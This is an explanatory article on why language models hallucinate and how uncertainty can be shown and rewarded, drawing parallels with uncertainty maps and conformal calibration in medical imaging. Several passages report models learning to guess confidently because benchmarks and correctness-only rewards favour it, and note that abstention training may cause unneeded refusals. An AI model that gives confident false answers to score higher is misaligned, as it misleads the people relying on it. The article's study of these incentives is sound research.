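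Suppose the training text contains every true fact of a certain kind, so that a model could safely reject any claim it has not seen. Guo and Li (2026) proved in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that a model with limited memory will still accept some false claims.

They treat the model as a filter, a compact data structure for testing whether an item belongs to a stored set. Programmers have long used such filters when a complete list would take too much space. A standard filter accepts everything on the list and, by mistake, a few other items.

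A fixed filter that accepts one claim in 1,024 has a 1 in 1,024 chance of accepting a randomly chosen fact. To be sure that one accepts the fact, we need about 1,024 different filters to choose from, and recording the choice takes 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Each further fact needs another 10 bits. In general, a filter that accepts every fact and wrongly accepts a share *q* of other claims needs at least log₂(1/*q*) bits per fact.

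An error rate of 1 in 1,024 sounds small, but there are often many false claims to test. Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a person who is not in the record, and the filter checks all 364 wrong dates. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one wrong date is:

| Memory per fact | False claims accepted | Chance of accepting a wrong birthday |
|---|---|---|
| 5 bits | 1 in 32 | almost 100% |
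| 10 bits | 1 in 1,024 | 30% |
| 15 bits | 1 in 32,768 | 1.1% |
| 20 bits | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.03% |

Guo and Li proved that a language model with too little memory uses it best by giving every fact the same high confidence, rather than by being unsure about everything. This holds when training penalises errors by log-loss, the usual penalty for wrong probabilities. The best solution gives most false claims a confidence of zero, but gives a share *q* of them exactly the same confidence as the facts. No confidence threshold can then remove these errors without also rejecting every fact.

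Abstention helps only if the model uses its memory differently. By Guo and Li's formula, a filter with 10 bits per fact can reduce its false acceptance rate from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 4 million if it may reject half of the true facts. With finite memory, the rate never reaches zero unless the filter rejects everything. This is a reason to train a model to abstain instead of adding a confidence cutoff afterwards.

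To test the prediction, Guo and Li trained a small network to recognise a list of 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The network gave some strings outside the list the same high confidence as those on it. Its scores carried about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for its error rates, so its use of memory was fairly close to optimal. Giving more weight to recognising listed strings made the network accept many more unlisted ones.

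The experiments also included a larger model, Qwen3.5-2B, trained on 10,000 13-digit numbers. Some versions learned random numbers and others real ISBNs, which identify books. The scores contained 14% to 22% more information than the theoretical minimum. The model's earlier training helped it learn faster but did not noticeably improve its final balance between memory and error.

In these experiments, the models judged claims rather than answering questions in sentences. The strings and numbers also had almost no pattern that a model could use to save memory. The theory is therefore most relevant to facts such as telephone numbers and dates, and less relevant to facts that follow from general knowledge.

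### Separating missing facts from badly stored ones

A single accuracy score cannot show whether a model never saw a fact or saw it and failed to store it. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, calculate the two kinds of error separately. In their setting, there are *N* questions, each with *K* equally likely answers. The model sees the answers to *M* questions and has *B* bits in which to store them. Its error rate is at least

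(*M*/*N*) × δ\*(*B*/*M*) + (1 − *M*/*N*) × (1 − 1/*K*)

The second term is for questions it never saw, where it can only guess. In the first term, δ\*(*r*) is the lowest possible error when the model has *r* bits for each fact it saw. To find it, solve this equation for the error rate *D*:

*r* = log₂*K* − *h*(*D*) − *D* log₂(*K* − 1)

where *h*(*D*) = −*D* log₂*D* − (1 − *D*) log₂(1 − *D*). The equation comes from the theory of lossy compression.

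With four possible answers, perfect storage takes two bits per fact. If the model has only one bit per fact, the formula gives an error rate of about 19%. If the training text covered 60% of the questions, the total error would be at least 0.6 × 0.19 + 0.4 × 0.75, or about 41%. Compression would account for 11 percentage points and missing facts for the other 30.

Reaching the 19% error rate requires compressing many facts together. A simpler system could store half of the answers perfectly and guess the rest, for an error rate of 37.5%. But it could also keep track of which answers it stored and decline the other questions, answering half of them without error. The compressed system gets 81% right, but nothing in its record shows which 19% are wrong. Storing facts for the highest accuracy can therefore make it harder to abstain on the questions the system would get wrong.

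Wang and colleagues tested real models by teaching them invented facts, each linking a random name to a digit from 0 to 9. They trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and used its rank as a rough measure of memory. These are Qwen3-8B's error rates on facts it had been taught:

| Facts taught | Rank 4 | Rank 16 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| 2,048 | 12% | 5% | 3% |
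| 8,192 | 70% | 38% | 11% |
| 28,672 | 88% | 86% | 71% |

Guessing would be wrong 90% of the time, and the lowest-rank adapter did little better on the largest set, so it had learned almost nothing usable from it. The model was also wrong about 90% of the time on names left out of training, however many facts it had learned, as the theory predicts. On 8,192 questions, the error rate was 45% when every answer was independent and 9% when each group of ten questions depended on a single fact.

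The results show that models can get facts wrong after seeing them, but limited memory is probably not the whole explanation. The rank-16 adapter could have kept 8,192 of the 28,672 facts as well as it did in the smaller test and guessed the rest, which would have given an error rate of 75%. Its actual error rate was 86%, so interference between facts, or training that did not make good use of the adapter, must have added errors. Wang and colleagues warn that interference can do this and that an adapter's rank is not the same as the number of bits in their theory.

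The wording of a question also affected the error rate. After learning 512 facts, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was wrong 3.5% of the time when the test closely followed the training wording and 15.2% of the time when the questions were paraphrased. A model's weights therefore also differ from a measurement because what a developer can recover from them depends on the prompt, whereas an MRI scanner's readings stay the same however a doctor phrases a question about them.

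A developer can adapt this experiment to find the cause of closed-book errors:

1. Invent several hundred facts and add most of them to the training data, each a known number of times. Keep the rest out.
2. Ask about every fact in the original wording and in a new one.
3. Record right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately for each group.

Wrong answers about the omitted facts show that the model guesses when it has no record. Errors on the included facts point to poor storage, and errors that appear only with new wording point to poor recall.

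### Sampling an answer or giving the best guess

Closed-book accuracy also depends on how the developer selects an answer from the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and these match how often each is right in such cases. Always giving the most probable answer has an error rate of 0.40. Drawing an answer at random in proportion to its probability has an error rate of

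1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54

Sampling an answer according to the model's probabilities is the text version of posterior sampling. Its error rate is never more than twice that of always choosing the most likely answer, and the ratio approaches two when the model is nearly certain. If two possible answers have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the error rate is 5% for choosing the more likely one and 9.5% for sampling.

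The best-guess rule is more accurate than sampling but gives less realistic results. Suppose the three answers are birthplaces, and the same probabilities apply to 1,000 people. The best-guess rule puts all 1,000 in the same city, although only about 600 were born there. Sampling gives each city about the right share of people but gets more individuals wrong. The program in Blau and Michaeli's experiment had the same problem as the best-guess rule when it turned too many handwritten digits into blanks.

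Preference training can move a model from sampling towards giving its best guess. Squaring the three probabilities, as in the earlier example of a reward for familiarity, and dividing the squares by their total gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Sampling from these lowers the model's error rate from 0.54 to 0.47, although it has learned no new facts. A developer who sees this improvement should also compare the most probable answer from each model, which would be the same. If that answer was usually wrong, sharpening the probabilities would make the sampled answers worse.

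One model can also have two quite different error rates because it can answer in these two ways. Miao and Kearns took the most likely completion when they asked for a particular fact, but let the model write freely when they measured hallucination. They warn that a model can do well on one test and badly on the other.

### What can stand in for a measurement

Search comes closest to supplying a real measurement, because it adds evidence from outside the weights. The developer can check the answer against the retrieved page, as with any supplied document. Even a search that covers only the training text eases the shortage of memory, because the model no longer has to store each fact. Kalai and Vempala make this argument for looking facts up in a database built from the training data. Search does not help with a fact that nobody published, and the model may still guess when the search finds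 nothing useful.

Checking whether repeated answers agree requires no outside source. The three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave were good evidence that it had no reliable record of the right one. But repeated answers all come from the same weights, so they can share the same error. In the letter-counting test, all ten answers were either 2 or 3, and both were wrong, so choosing the more common answer would not have helped.

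The example with three possible answers shows why. Two random draws from probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 agree 46% of the time, whichever answer is correct. Agreement measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are, while a scanner reading depends on the patient. Repeated answers, like several reconstructions made by one network from the same scan, can show where the network is unsure, but not where its training leads it to the same error every time.

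Signals inside the model may reveal more than its answers do. Kalai and Vempala cite studies in which researchers detected hallucinations from a model's internal state, its token probabilities or its answers to further questions. Such signals could help when the weights contain a correct fact but the prompt fails to bring it out. The memory limit still applies, because Guo and Li's bound covers any yes-or-no decision based on the stored information. If a model already made the best use of its memory, no detector that relied on the weights alone could reduce false acceptances without also rejecting more facts.

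Developers can also use invented facts to test these signals. A detector that separates the omitted names from the included ones can recognise unfamiliar names, which would catch some guesses. Developers should then test whether, among the included facts, it can separate those the model recalls correctly from those it gets wrong. A detector that fails this test will miss errors that come from lossy storage, where the name is familiar but the answer is false.

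## Showing uncertainty: image maps and their text counterparts

Detecting a doubtful claim helps readers only if they can see which claim it is. Imaging researchers mark the doubtful places in an image on an uncertainty map. They make these maps mainly by comparing many reconstructions of the same scan or by measuring a network's errors on earlier scans.

### Maps from repeated samples

A diffusion model returns a different picture each time it starts from new random noise, even for the same measurement. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models for Magnetic Resonance Fingerprinting* (2024) ran such a model ten times on one low-quality brain scan and calculated the standard deviation of the ten values at each pixel. Errors were larger where the samples varied more, mainly in the fluid around the brain and in the surrounding fat and skull.

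This kind of map treats each pixel separately. In the two-pixel example, where the scanner records only an average of 5, a program might return (2, 8) half the time and (8, 2) the other half. The map then gives each pixel a standard deviation of 3. It shows that either value could be wrong, but not that the two must add up to 10.

The map is also only as good as the samples. In *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss*, Remy, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) used a score called Mira to check diffusion models on three imaging problems, one of them MRI. Mira compares how often the true image falls in a region with the share of samples that fall there. A calibrated model scores 2/3, and an overconfident one scores less. The models scored between 0.51 and 0.61, so their samples were too alike. More of the usual training did not fix this.

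Remy and colleagues then trained the models on a test of coverage. The test picks a reference image and counts how many samples lie closer to it than the true image does. If the samples and the true image come from the same distribution, the true image is equally likely to have any rank, and the training penalises departures from this. The training widened the spread of the samples by 15% to 58% and brought the Mira score into the calibrated range on all three problems. The average picture was as accurate as before on two problems but lost 0.8 decibels on MRI.

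The improvement on MRI depended on how many denoising steps the sampler used. Remy and colleagues trained the model with 20. With 100 or 500, its Mira score fell below that of a model without the coverage training. Anyone who changes the sampler therefore has to test the map again.

Many diffusion methods have a further problem because they use the measurement only while sampling. At each step, they must estimate how well the clean images that could lie behind a noisy picture fit the measurement. Averaging over all of these images takes too long, so the common method of diffusion posterior sampling uses only their mean. Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, found that shortcuts like this tend to make the spread too wide or too narrow partway through sampling. The final samples can then give the possible answers the wrong weights or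 contain hallucinations. This can happen even when the forward operator is linear and the posterior has a single peak, if the prior has several. *Calibrated Test-Time Guidance for Bayesian Inference* (2026) proves that the common approximations settle on a biased value however long they run.

### Why a shared error looks safe

The average squared error of a sample has two parts:

average squared error = (error of the samples' mean)² + variance of the samples

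The map shows only the variance. Suppose a pixel inside a cyst has a true value of 80. The training scans contained few cysts, so all ten samples show ordinary tissue there, with values between 29 and 31. The standard deviation is at most about 1, so the map marks the pixel as reliable even though the error is about 50. Drawing a thousand samples would only measure the small spread more precisely. Iagaru and colleagues warn that sample variance can make a hallucination look like a feature reconstructed with confidence.

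Comparing several networks has the same weakness if they learned from similar data. *IRSDE-Despeckle* (2026), a study of noise removal in ultrasound, trained five versions of a model on different parts of its data. Images on which the versions disagreed more tended to have larger errors. The paper treats a mismatch between disagreement and error as a way to tell systematic faults from uncertainty. Finding such a mismatch requires the true image, so a hospital can do it when testing a system but not when scanning a new patient.

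Uncertainty maps catch some invented details. In an MRI example in *QUTCC* (2025), two methods each added a feature missing from the true image, and both maps marked the area as highly uncertain. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2026) compares two kinds of map on knee scans and finds that only one matched the pattern of the actual errors. These are selected images, so we can't tell from them how often a map misses an invented detail.

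### Conformal calibration with 99 patients

Conformal calibration uses a method's past errors to set the width of the method's intervals. Suppose a hospital wants an interval for one pixel's value and will accept intervals that miss the true value 10% of the time.

1. The hospital collects 99 cases in which the patient had both a fast scan and a complete one. The developers must not have used these cases for training.
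2. For each case, the network predicts the pixel's value and a provisional margin of error. The hospital divides the actual error by this margin to get a score. An error of 6 with a margin of 4 gives 1.5.
3. The hospital sorts the 99 scores and takes the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 1.8.
4. For each new patient, the hospital multiplies the provisional margin by 1.8. If the network predicts 120 with a margin of 5, the interval runs from 111 to 129.

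The 90th score is the right one because the new patient brings the total to 100 cases. If the new case is like the others, its score is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. When it is, the interval contains the true value. *CHEM* applies the same rule, written as the (1 − α)(1 + 1/*N*) quantile of *N* scores, which is also the 90th smallest when α = 0.1 and *N* = 99.

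This argument holds even if the network is inaccurate and its provisional margins are poor. Poor margins lead to wide intervals, or to intervals that are too wide in easy places and too narrow in hard ones. The provisional margins can also come from the spread of samples. *Posterior-Variance-Based Error Quantification for Inverse Problems in Imaging* (2022) sets error limits according to the estimated posterior variance. But the calibrated interval still misses the hidden cyst, because a standard deviation of 1 multiplied by 1.8 is still tiny, and the cyst counts as one of the permitted misses.

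Hospitals seldom have 99 complete scans to spare for every machine and body part. *Self-supervised Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty Quantification in Imaging Problems* (2025) offers a way to calibrate from noisy measurements alone, using a statistical estimate of the error in place of the true image. Its experiments cover noise removal and deblurring, so they don't show whether the method would work for MRI with skipped readings.

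In *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging*, Angelopoulos, Kohli and colleagues (2022) calibrated whole maps instead of single pixels. They compared four ways to set a provisional margin around each pixel's predicted value. The best was quantile regression, which trains a network to predict a low and a high value that the true value should usually fall between. They then scaled all the margins by one number, chosen so that, with 90% confidence, the intervals miss at most 10% of pixels on average across new images.

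That confidence requires more data than the ranking rule does. The simplest version of their method adds a safety margin of √(log(1/δ)/(2*n*)) to the average miss rate on *n* calibration images, where δ is the accepted chance of failure. With 99 images and δ = 0.1, the margin is 10.8%, so even a miss rate of zero would not meet a 10% limit. With the 3,474 knee images that Angelopoulos and colleagues used, the margin is 1.8%. Their experiments used formulas that give smaller margins.

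In one experiment, the map also showed which pixel values came directly from the measurement. Angelopoulos and colleagues kept only every fourth pixel in each direction of microscope pictures of a fruit fly's brain, and trained a network to restore the rest. The intervals shrank to zero at the pixels they had kept, because the network already had those values.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over patients. Suppose 90% of a hospital's patients are easy to scan and 10% are hard, and the intervals contain the true value for 99% of the easy patients but only 9% of the hard ones. The overall rate is still 90%, but a doctor with a hard patient has almost no protection, and she can't learn this from the guarantee. Remy and colleagues note that no method can promise the right coverage for every measurement without assumptions about the data.

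The figure is also an average over possible calibration sets. If many hospitals each calibrated on 99 of their own cases, their actual coverage would vary around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

A map's guarantee also averages over regions. One of the knee images has 102,400 pixels (320 × 320), and a 10% tolerance lets the intervals miss 10,240 of them. A 20 × 20 lesion covers 400 pixels. The intervals could miss every lesion in every patient and still meet the target, because dark background and uniform tissue are easy to predict. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore recommend sorting pixels into four groups by interval width and checking the miss rate in each. A hospital could run the same check on lesions alone if experts had marked them.

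Calibration on one population does not carry over to another. If the hospital in the example opened a clinic where 40% of the patients were hard to scan, coverage there would fall to 63%. Coverage could also fall for a network like the one Bhadra and colleagues trained on adult brains, which produced false structures in children's scans. The ranking argument assumes that the new patient could just as well have been one of the 99, which is false for a child if all 99 were adults.

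Good average coverage does not make a map useful either. According to Remy and colleagues, a program that returned scans of randomly chosen other people would have correct coverage on average, because its samples would vary exactly as much as patients do.

### From coloured maps to masks

Adame, Csillag and Goedert (2025) call maps of interval widths unintuitive. In *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformal Generative Models*, they propose a mask that divides the picture into trusted and untrusted parts. They generate several versions of an enlarged photograph, measure how much the versions vary around each pixel, and trust only the pixels where this variation is below a threshold. They set the threshold so that the largest error in the trusted part stays, on average, below a chosen limit.

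*What's Behind the Mask* (2022) claims that, with high probability, its method keeps the distance between the masked reconstruction and the masked true image below a set limit. Adame and colleagues nevertheless write that the method came with no probabilistic guarantee.

Reusing training images for calibration weakens the guarantee. Adame and colleagues calculated that if 50 of 99 calibration images had come from the training data, the guaranteed limit on the average error would double. This matters for large commercial models because few outsiders know what data they were trained on.

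Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Trustworthy Endoscopic Super-Resolution*, built masks fast enough for live surgical video. A small separate network reads the internal features of the program that enlarges the picture and predicts the error at each pixel. They counted a pixel as a failure if its error exceeded about 8% of the full brightness range, and chose a threshold to limit the share of failures that the mask would miss. These are the averages over 100 random divisions of the test videos:

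| Enlargement | Tolerated misses | Failures missed | Share of picture masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 10% | 10.8% | 2.7% |
| Twofold | 5% | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Fourfold | 10% | 9.6% | 4.0% |
| Fourfold | 5% | 4.6% | 5.4% |

The results are close to the targets, and the masks leave most of the picture visible. But failure is defined in terms of brightness and colour, so an invented blood vessel in nearly the right shade would count as a success.

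CHEM addresses this by working with patterns instead of pixels. It uses wavelets or shearlets, which describe an image as a sum of small patterns, each with a position, a scale and sometimes a direction. It calibrates an interval for the strength of each pattern and measures how far the true strength lies outside that interval. A false structure usually concentrates in a few patterns, whereas noise spreads over many. Suppose an error has a total size of 12, measured as the square root of the sum of squares. If it falls evenly on 4 patterns, each is off by 6, but if it is spread over 144, each is off by only 1. With an interval of ±2, CHEM would detect the false structure but not the noise.

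CHEM picked out distinct false textures in galaxy pictures produced by a U-Net trained to minimise squared error. It also found that models with similar accuracy can hallucinate to different degrees. CHEM can help a developer choose a model and find the false textures it tends to produce, but it cannot check a new picture because the calculation needs the true image.

### Whether doctors read scans better with a map

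*A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) suggests that showing uncertainty or hallucination maps beside the image can guide its interpretation. This is a reasonable hope, but there is little evidence for it. Angelopoulos and colleagues, Adame and colleagues, and Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu all compared their maps or masks with true images, but none measured whether doctors made better decisions with them than without them.

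A direct test would have radiologists read the same scans with and without uncertainty maps, some weeks apart, and record missed lesions, false alarms and reading time. It should include cases where the map shows low uncertainty over a real error, because a doctor who trusts the map may look less carefully there. Doctors could also learn to ignore a map that marks every edge and every lesion as uncertain.

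### Why abstention is a poor counterpart

Abstention, the proposed counterpart of an uncertainty map, works poorly for any answer with more than one claim. Suppose a language model writes this biography of an invented person:

> Elena Marsh was a chemist. She was born in Leeds in 1931 and later won the Harcourt Medal.

The text contains four claims. In fact, Marsh was a chemist born in 1931, but she came from York and never won the medal. If the four claims had independent chances of 94%, 45%, 85% and 94% of being right, the chance of all four being right would be 34%. A model that answered only when it was 90% sure of the whole text would decline, and the reader would lose two correct facts. The refusal also wouldn't show that the birthplace was the least certain claim.

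Abstaining is most like an uncertainty map when the question has a one-word answer, because there is only one part to mark as uncertain. Even then, a reader might prefer "Leeds, but this is a guess" to no answer, because a guess gives her something to look up.

### Four ways to mark up a biography

Four other methods are more like a map. To compare them, suppose the developer turns each claim about Marsh into a question and has the model answer it ten times. The model answers "chemist" all ten times. For the year, it answers "1931" nine times and "1932" once. For the birthplace, it answers Leeds five times, York three times and Hull twice. It names the Harcourt Medal all ten times.

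**Claim-by-claim confidence** attaches a probability to each claim. The developer checks several thousand earlier claims and records how often those with each level of agreement were right. Suppose the figures are 94% for ten matching answers, 85% for nine and 45% for five. The biography can show these numbers beside its claims. They have the same limitation as the width of an interval in an image. The 94% is an average over many claims, so it doesn't reveal that the claim about the medal is among the 6% that are wrong.

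**Removal with a conformal guarantee** deletes doubtful claims so that the rest have at least a chosen probability of all being true. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) introduced the method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. The calculation with 99 cases is nearly the same as for a pixel. Experts check every claim in 99 biographies, and for each one the developer records the highest level of agreement that a false claim received. The 90th smallest of these numbers becomes the cutoff, and the system deletes every claim at or below it. A new biography of the same kind then has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims.

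If the cutoff is nine out of ten, the system deletes Marsh's birthplace and birth year but keeps the false medal, so her biography is one of the permitted failures. The method also breaks down if the model is often consistent in its false claims. If ten or more of the 99 biographies contained a false claim with full agreement, the cutoff would be ten out of ten and the system would delete everything.

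Mohri and Hashimoto reported guarantees of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original text, on tasks that included biographies and mathematics. Their method judges each claim separately, which causes trouble when one sentence depends on another. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, Rubin-Toles and colleagues (2025) required each step of a mathematical argument to follow from steps the system also kept. They retained at least 80% of the claims at a 90% target.

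**Semantic entropy** measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, grouped answers that implied each other and calculated

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. The five, three and two answers about Marsh's birthplace give 1.49 bits. Her birth year gives 0.47 bits, and her profession and the medal give 0. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, the method's AUC for detecting wrong answers was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version of entropy that ignored meaning. Farquhar and colleagues aimed it at arbitrary errors and did not expect it to catch those that a model makes every time.

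A newer method does not need repeated answers. Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained a small classifier on a model's internal activity to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model writes them. They labeled the training examples by checking them against web searches. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the classifier had an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. Of the text methods here, this is the most similar to the separate error network for surgical video. Because it learns from checked facts, it could also catch some errors that a model makes consistently.

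**Calibrated verbal hedges** express uncertainty in the sentence itself. "Probably" is calibrated if claims marked with it are true about as often as readers expect from the word. Band and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, trained a model to write passages that let readers make well-calibrated predictions. But *MetaFaith* (2025) found that language models' wording mostly fails to match their internal uncertainty, and that ordinary prompts helped only a little. A prompting method based on human self-monitoring improved the match by up to 61%.

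Here is Marsh's biography after each treatment:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Claim-by-claim confidence | Elena Marsh was a chemist (94%). She was born in Leeds (45%) in 1931 (85%) and later won the Harcourt Medal (94%). |
| Conformal removal | Elena Marsh was a chemist. She later won the Harcourt Medal. |
| Semantic entropy | Elena Marsh was a chemist (0 bits). She was born in Leeds (1.49 bits) in 1931 (0.47 bits) and later won the Harcourt Medal (0 bits). |
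| Verbal hedges | Elena Marsh was almost certainly a chemist. She was probably born in 1931, possibly in Leeds, and almost certainly won the Harcourt Medal. |

All four treatments draw attention to the birthplace or remove it, but present the false medal with full confidence. Each relied on the same repeated answers, so none caught the error those answers shared, much as a map made from sample images can't reveal a cyst missing from all of them. Searching for lists of medal winners would be a better check.

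A reader of the shortened biography also cannot tell that conformal removal deleted anything, whereas a mask over a picture leaves a visible patch. A developer could add a note that the system removed two uncertain claims.

### Where the doubt comes from

Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu left the program that enlarges the picture unchanged, trained a separate network on its measured errors, and set the threshold using cases that neither the program nor the network had learned from. Some maps are less independent of the picture. Angelopoulos and colleagues trained the picture and the provisional margins together, and sample maps come from the same model as the picture. Even so, the final calibration is separate from producing the picture, and nobody trains the map to please its reader.

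Preference training shapes a language model's hedges as well as the rest of its answer. If raters mark down hedged wording, training will remove "possibly" from the sentence about Leeds whether or not the model has learned where Marsh was born. Developers can avoid this by computing confidence separately, with a classifier or a conformal cutoff, and adding it to the text afterwards. They need to recalibrate these tools after each round of preference training, because training changes how often the model gives the same answer across samples, just as extra denoising steps changed the MRI model's samples.

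Text is also more sensitive than an image to a single error. Changing one of 102,400 pixels rarely affects a diagnosis, although changing a few hundred might. Changing the name in a biography can make every sentence false, even if each is true of somebody else. This is why Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee requires all the remaining claims to be correct. A guarantee like the one for knee images would allow five false claims in a fifty-claim answer, and the name could be one of them.

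When claims depend on each other, showing a separate confidence for each can mislead. If the model may have confused two chemists called Marsh, separate percentages for birthplace, birth year and medal would suggest three independent doubts when there is only one. A note at the top saying that the answer may be about the wrong person would be more useful.

### How readers respond to marked text

Research on text has tested the effect of showing uncertainty on readers more directly than the imaging papers did. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically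 significant.

Without such cues, people tend to trust models too much. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that readers of ordinary explanations overestimated how often the model was right. Longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers overestimated the model less when the wording reflected its internal confidence.

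Highlighting text by confidence can also help. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti and colleagues had people compare products with an AI search tool. People relied too heavily on its wrong answers, but those who saw colour-coded confidence spotted far more errors and made more accurate decisions.

How useful the colours are depends on what they measure. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers code suggestions with some words highlighted. The programmers worked faster and made more precise corrections when the highlights marked words that a separate model predicted a programmer would edit. Highlighting words to which the code-writing model had given low probability was no better than highlighting nothing. A word can have low probability only because there are several good ways to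 write it, so these highlights directed the programmers to places that needed no attention.

These experiments used particular tasks and older models, and most participants were not experts relying on the answers in their own work. A developer who adds confidence marks to a medical tool would still need to test it with its intended users. The test should count how often they accept false claims marked as high-confidence, such as Marsh's medal, and how often they catch false claims that the display has flagged.

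## Setting the reward so that accuracy and admitted ignorance pay

Preference training can remove hedges and warnings from a model's answers, so a developer who wants to keep them has to change what the model is rewarded for. Imaging researchers handle a similar problem by adding two terms and choosing a weight for each.

### From the imaging loss to a text reward

Many image-restoration networks learn by minimising a loss of this form:

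loss = distortion + λ × divergence from real images

The weight λ sets how much error the developer accepts to gain realism. Blau and Michaeli used such a weight to train their digit network. λ should be small in software that reconstructs medical scans, but it can be larger in a program for old family photographs, where an invented eyelash does little harm.

The text counterpart is a reward, which training maximises:

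reward = preference score + λ × checked score

The checked score comes from comparing the answer with a reference or source, and it needs a value for right answers, wrong answers and refusals. λ is the weight on the accuracy term, so a medical tool needs a large λ. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model stays in place. No theorem implies that raising λ must lower the preference score, so the developer has to measure both scores.

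*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses a reward much like this one. A checker counts the claims in an answer, *T*, and the true ones among them, *F*. The reward is

*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ × (1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference model's, otherwise 0)

The three terms reward precision, detail and general quality. Suppose one answer makes ten claims, eight of them true, and another makes four, all true. If the quality term is equal, the shorter answer scores higher at λ = 0.1, by 0.96 to 0.95. At λ = 0.2, the longer one scores higher, by 1.17 to 1.12, so a small change in λ is enough to make four more true claims outweigh two false ones.

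*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a factual reward with a preference model's score and a length penalty. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds the average factuality of the model's reasoning steps to a reward for the final answer.

### When a limit works better than a weight

In a weighted sum, a high score for style can outweigh the penalty for a false claim. In the earlier invented example, the reward model scored a confident false answer 2.0 and a hedged correct one 0.0. If the checked score is one point higher for correct answers than for false ones, the false answer still wins at any λ below 2. Preference scores also have no natural unit, so a λ that works with one reward model may be far too small for another.

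A hard constraint prevents this exchange. The developer can withhold all reward from any answer that contains a false claim, however well it reads. Or the developer can cap false claims at, say, 2% and look for the model with the highest preference score within that limit. Training can enforce the cap by raising λ while the error rate is above it and lowering λ once the rate falls below it.

Constraints suit errors that good writing cannot make up for, such as a wrong drug dose, but they need a reliable checker. If a checker wrongly flagged 5% of true claims, independently of one another, a constraint would reject about 40% of answers with ten true claims and no false ones. With a weighted sum, each false alarm would reduce the reward only slightly. For a similar reason, imaging researchers require exact agreement only with clean readings.

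### Why right-or-wrong marking favours guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is never worse. Even a guess at someone's birthday, with a one-in-365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues use this to explain why hallucinations persist through post-training.

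Suppose two models each know the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions. The first declines to answer the remaining 300, while the second guesses and gets 60 of them right. The second model would place higher on a leaderboard ranked by accuracy, with 76% against 70%, even though it gave 240 false answers and the first gave none.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025, including GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. Nine used right-or-wrong marking and gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers from 1 to 10, and under its rubric "I don't know" may score below a fair answer containing a hallucination. Right-or-wrong marking also rewards systems that search the web for guessing when they find nothing useful.

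Training on correctness alone creates the same incentive. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards, a drop they call the "hallucination tax".

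Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The same model now declined to answer 85% of the unanswerable word problems and 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions. Its accuracy fell from 90% to 85% on school mathematics and from 57% to 50% on a small set of competition problems.

All five tests with answerable questions were mathematical, so the results do not show how many answerable factual questions the model would now decline. The training data may also have taught the model to refuse some questions unnecessarily, because about 13% of the supposedly unanswerable problems in a sample failed a check by two of the researchers.

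### A penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

To remove the incentive to guess, give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*c* for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns, on average,

*p* − *c*(1 − *p*)

This is positive when *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). For answering to pay only above a chosen confidence *t*, set *c*/(1 + *c*) equal to *t*, which gives

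*c* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

At *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (Kalai and colleagues print 2, but their formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure would score 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 on average by answering, so it should abstain. A model that is 90% sure would score 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6, so it should answer.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses the same rule and suggests penalties of 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis. With a penalty of 100, answering increases the expected reward only when the model is more than 99% sure.

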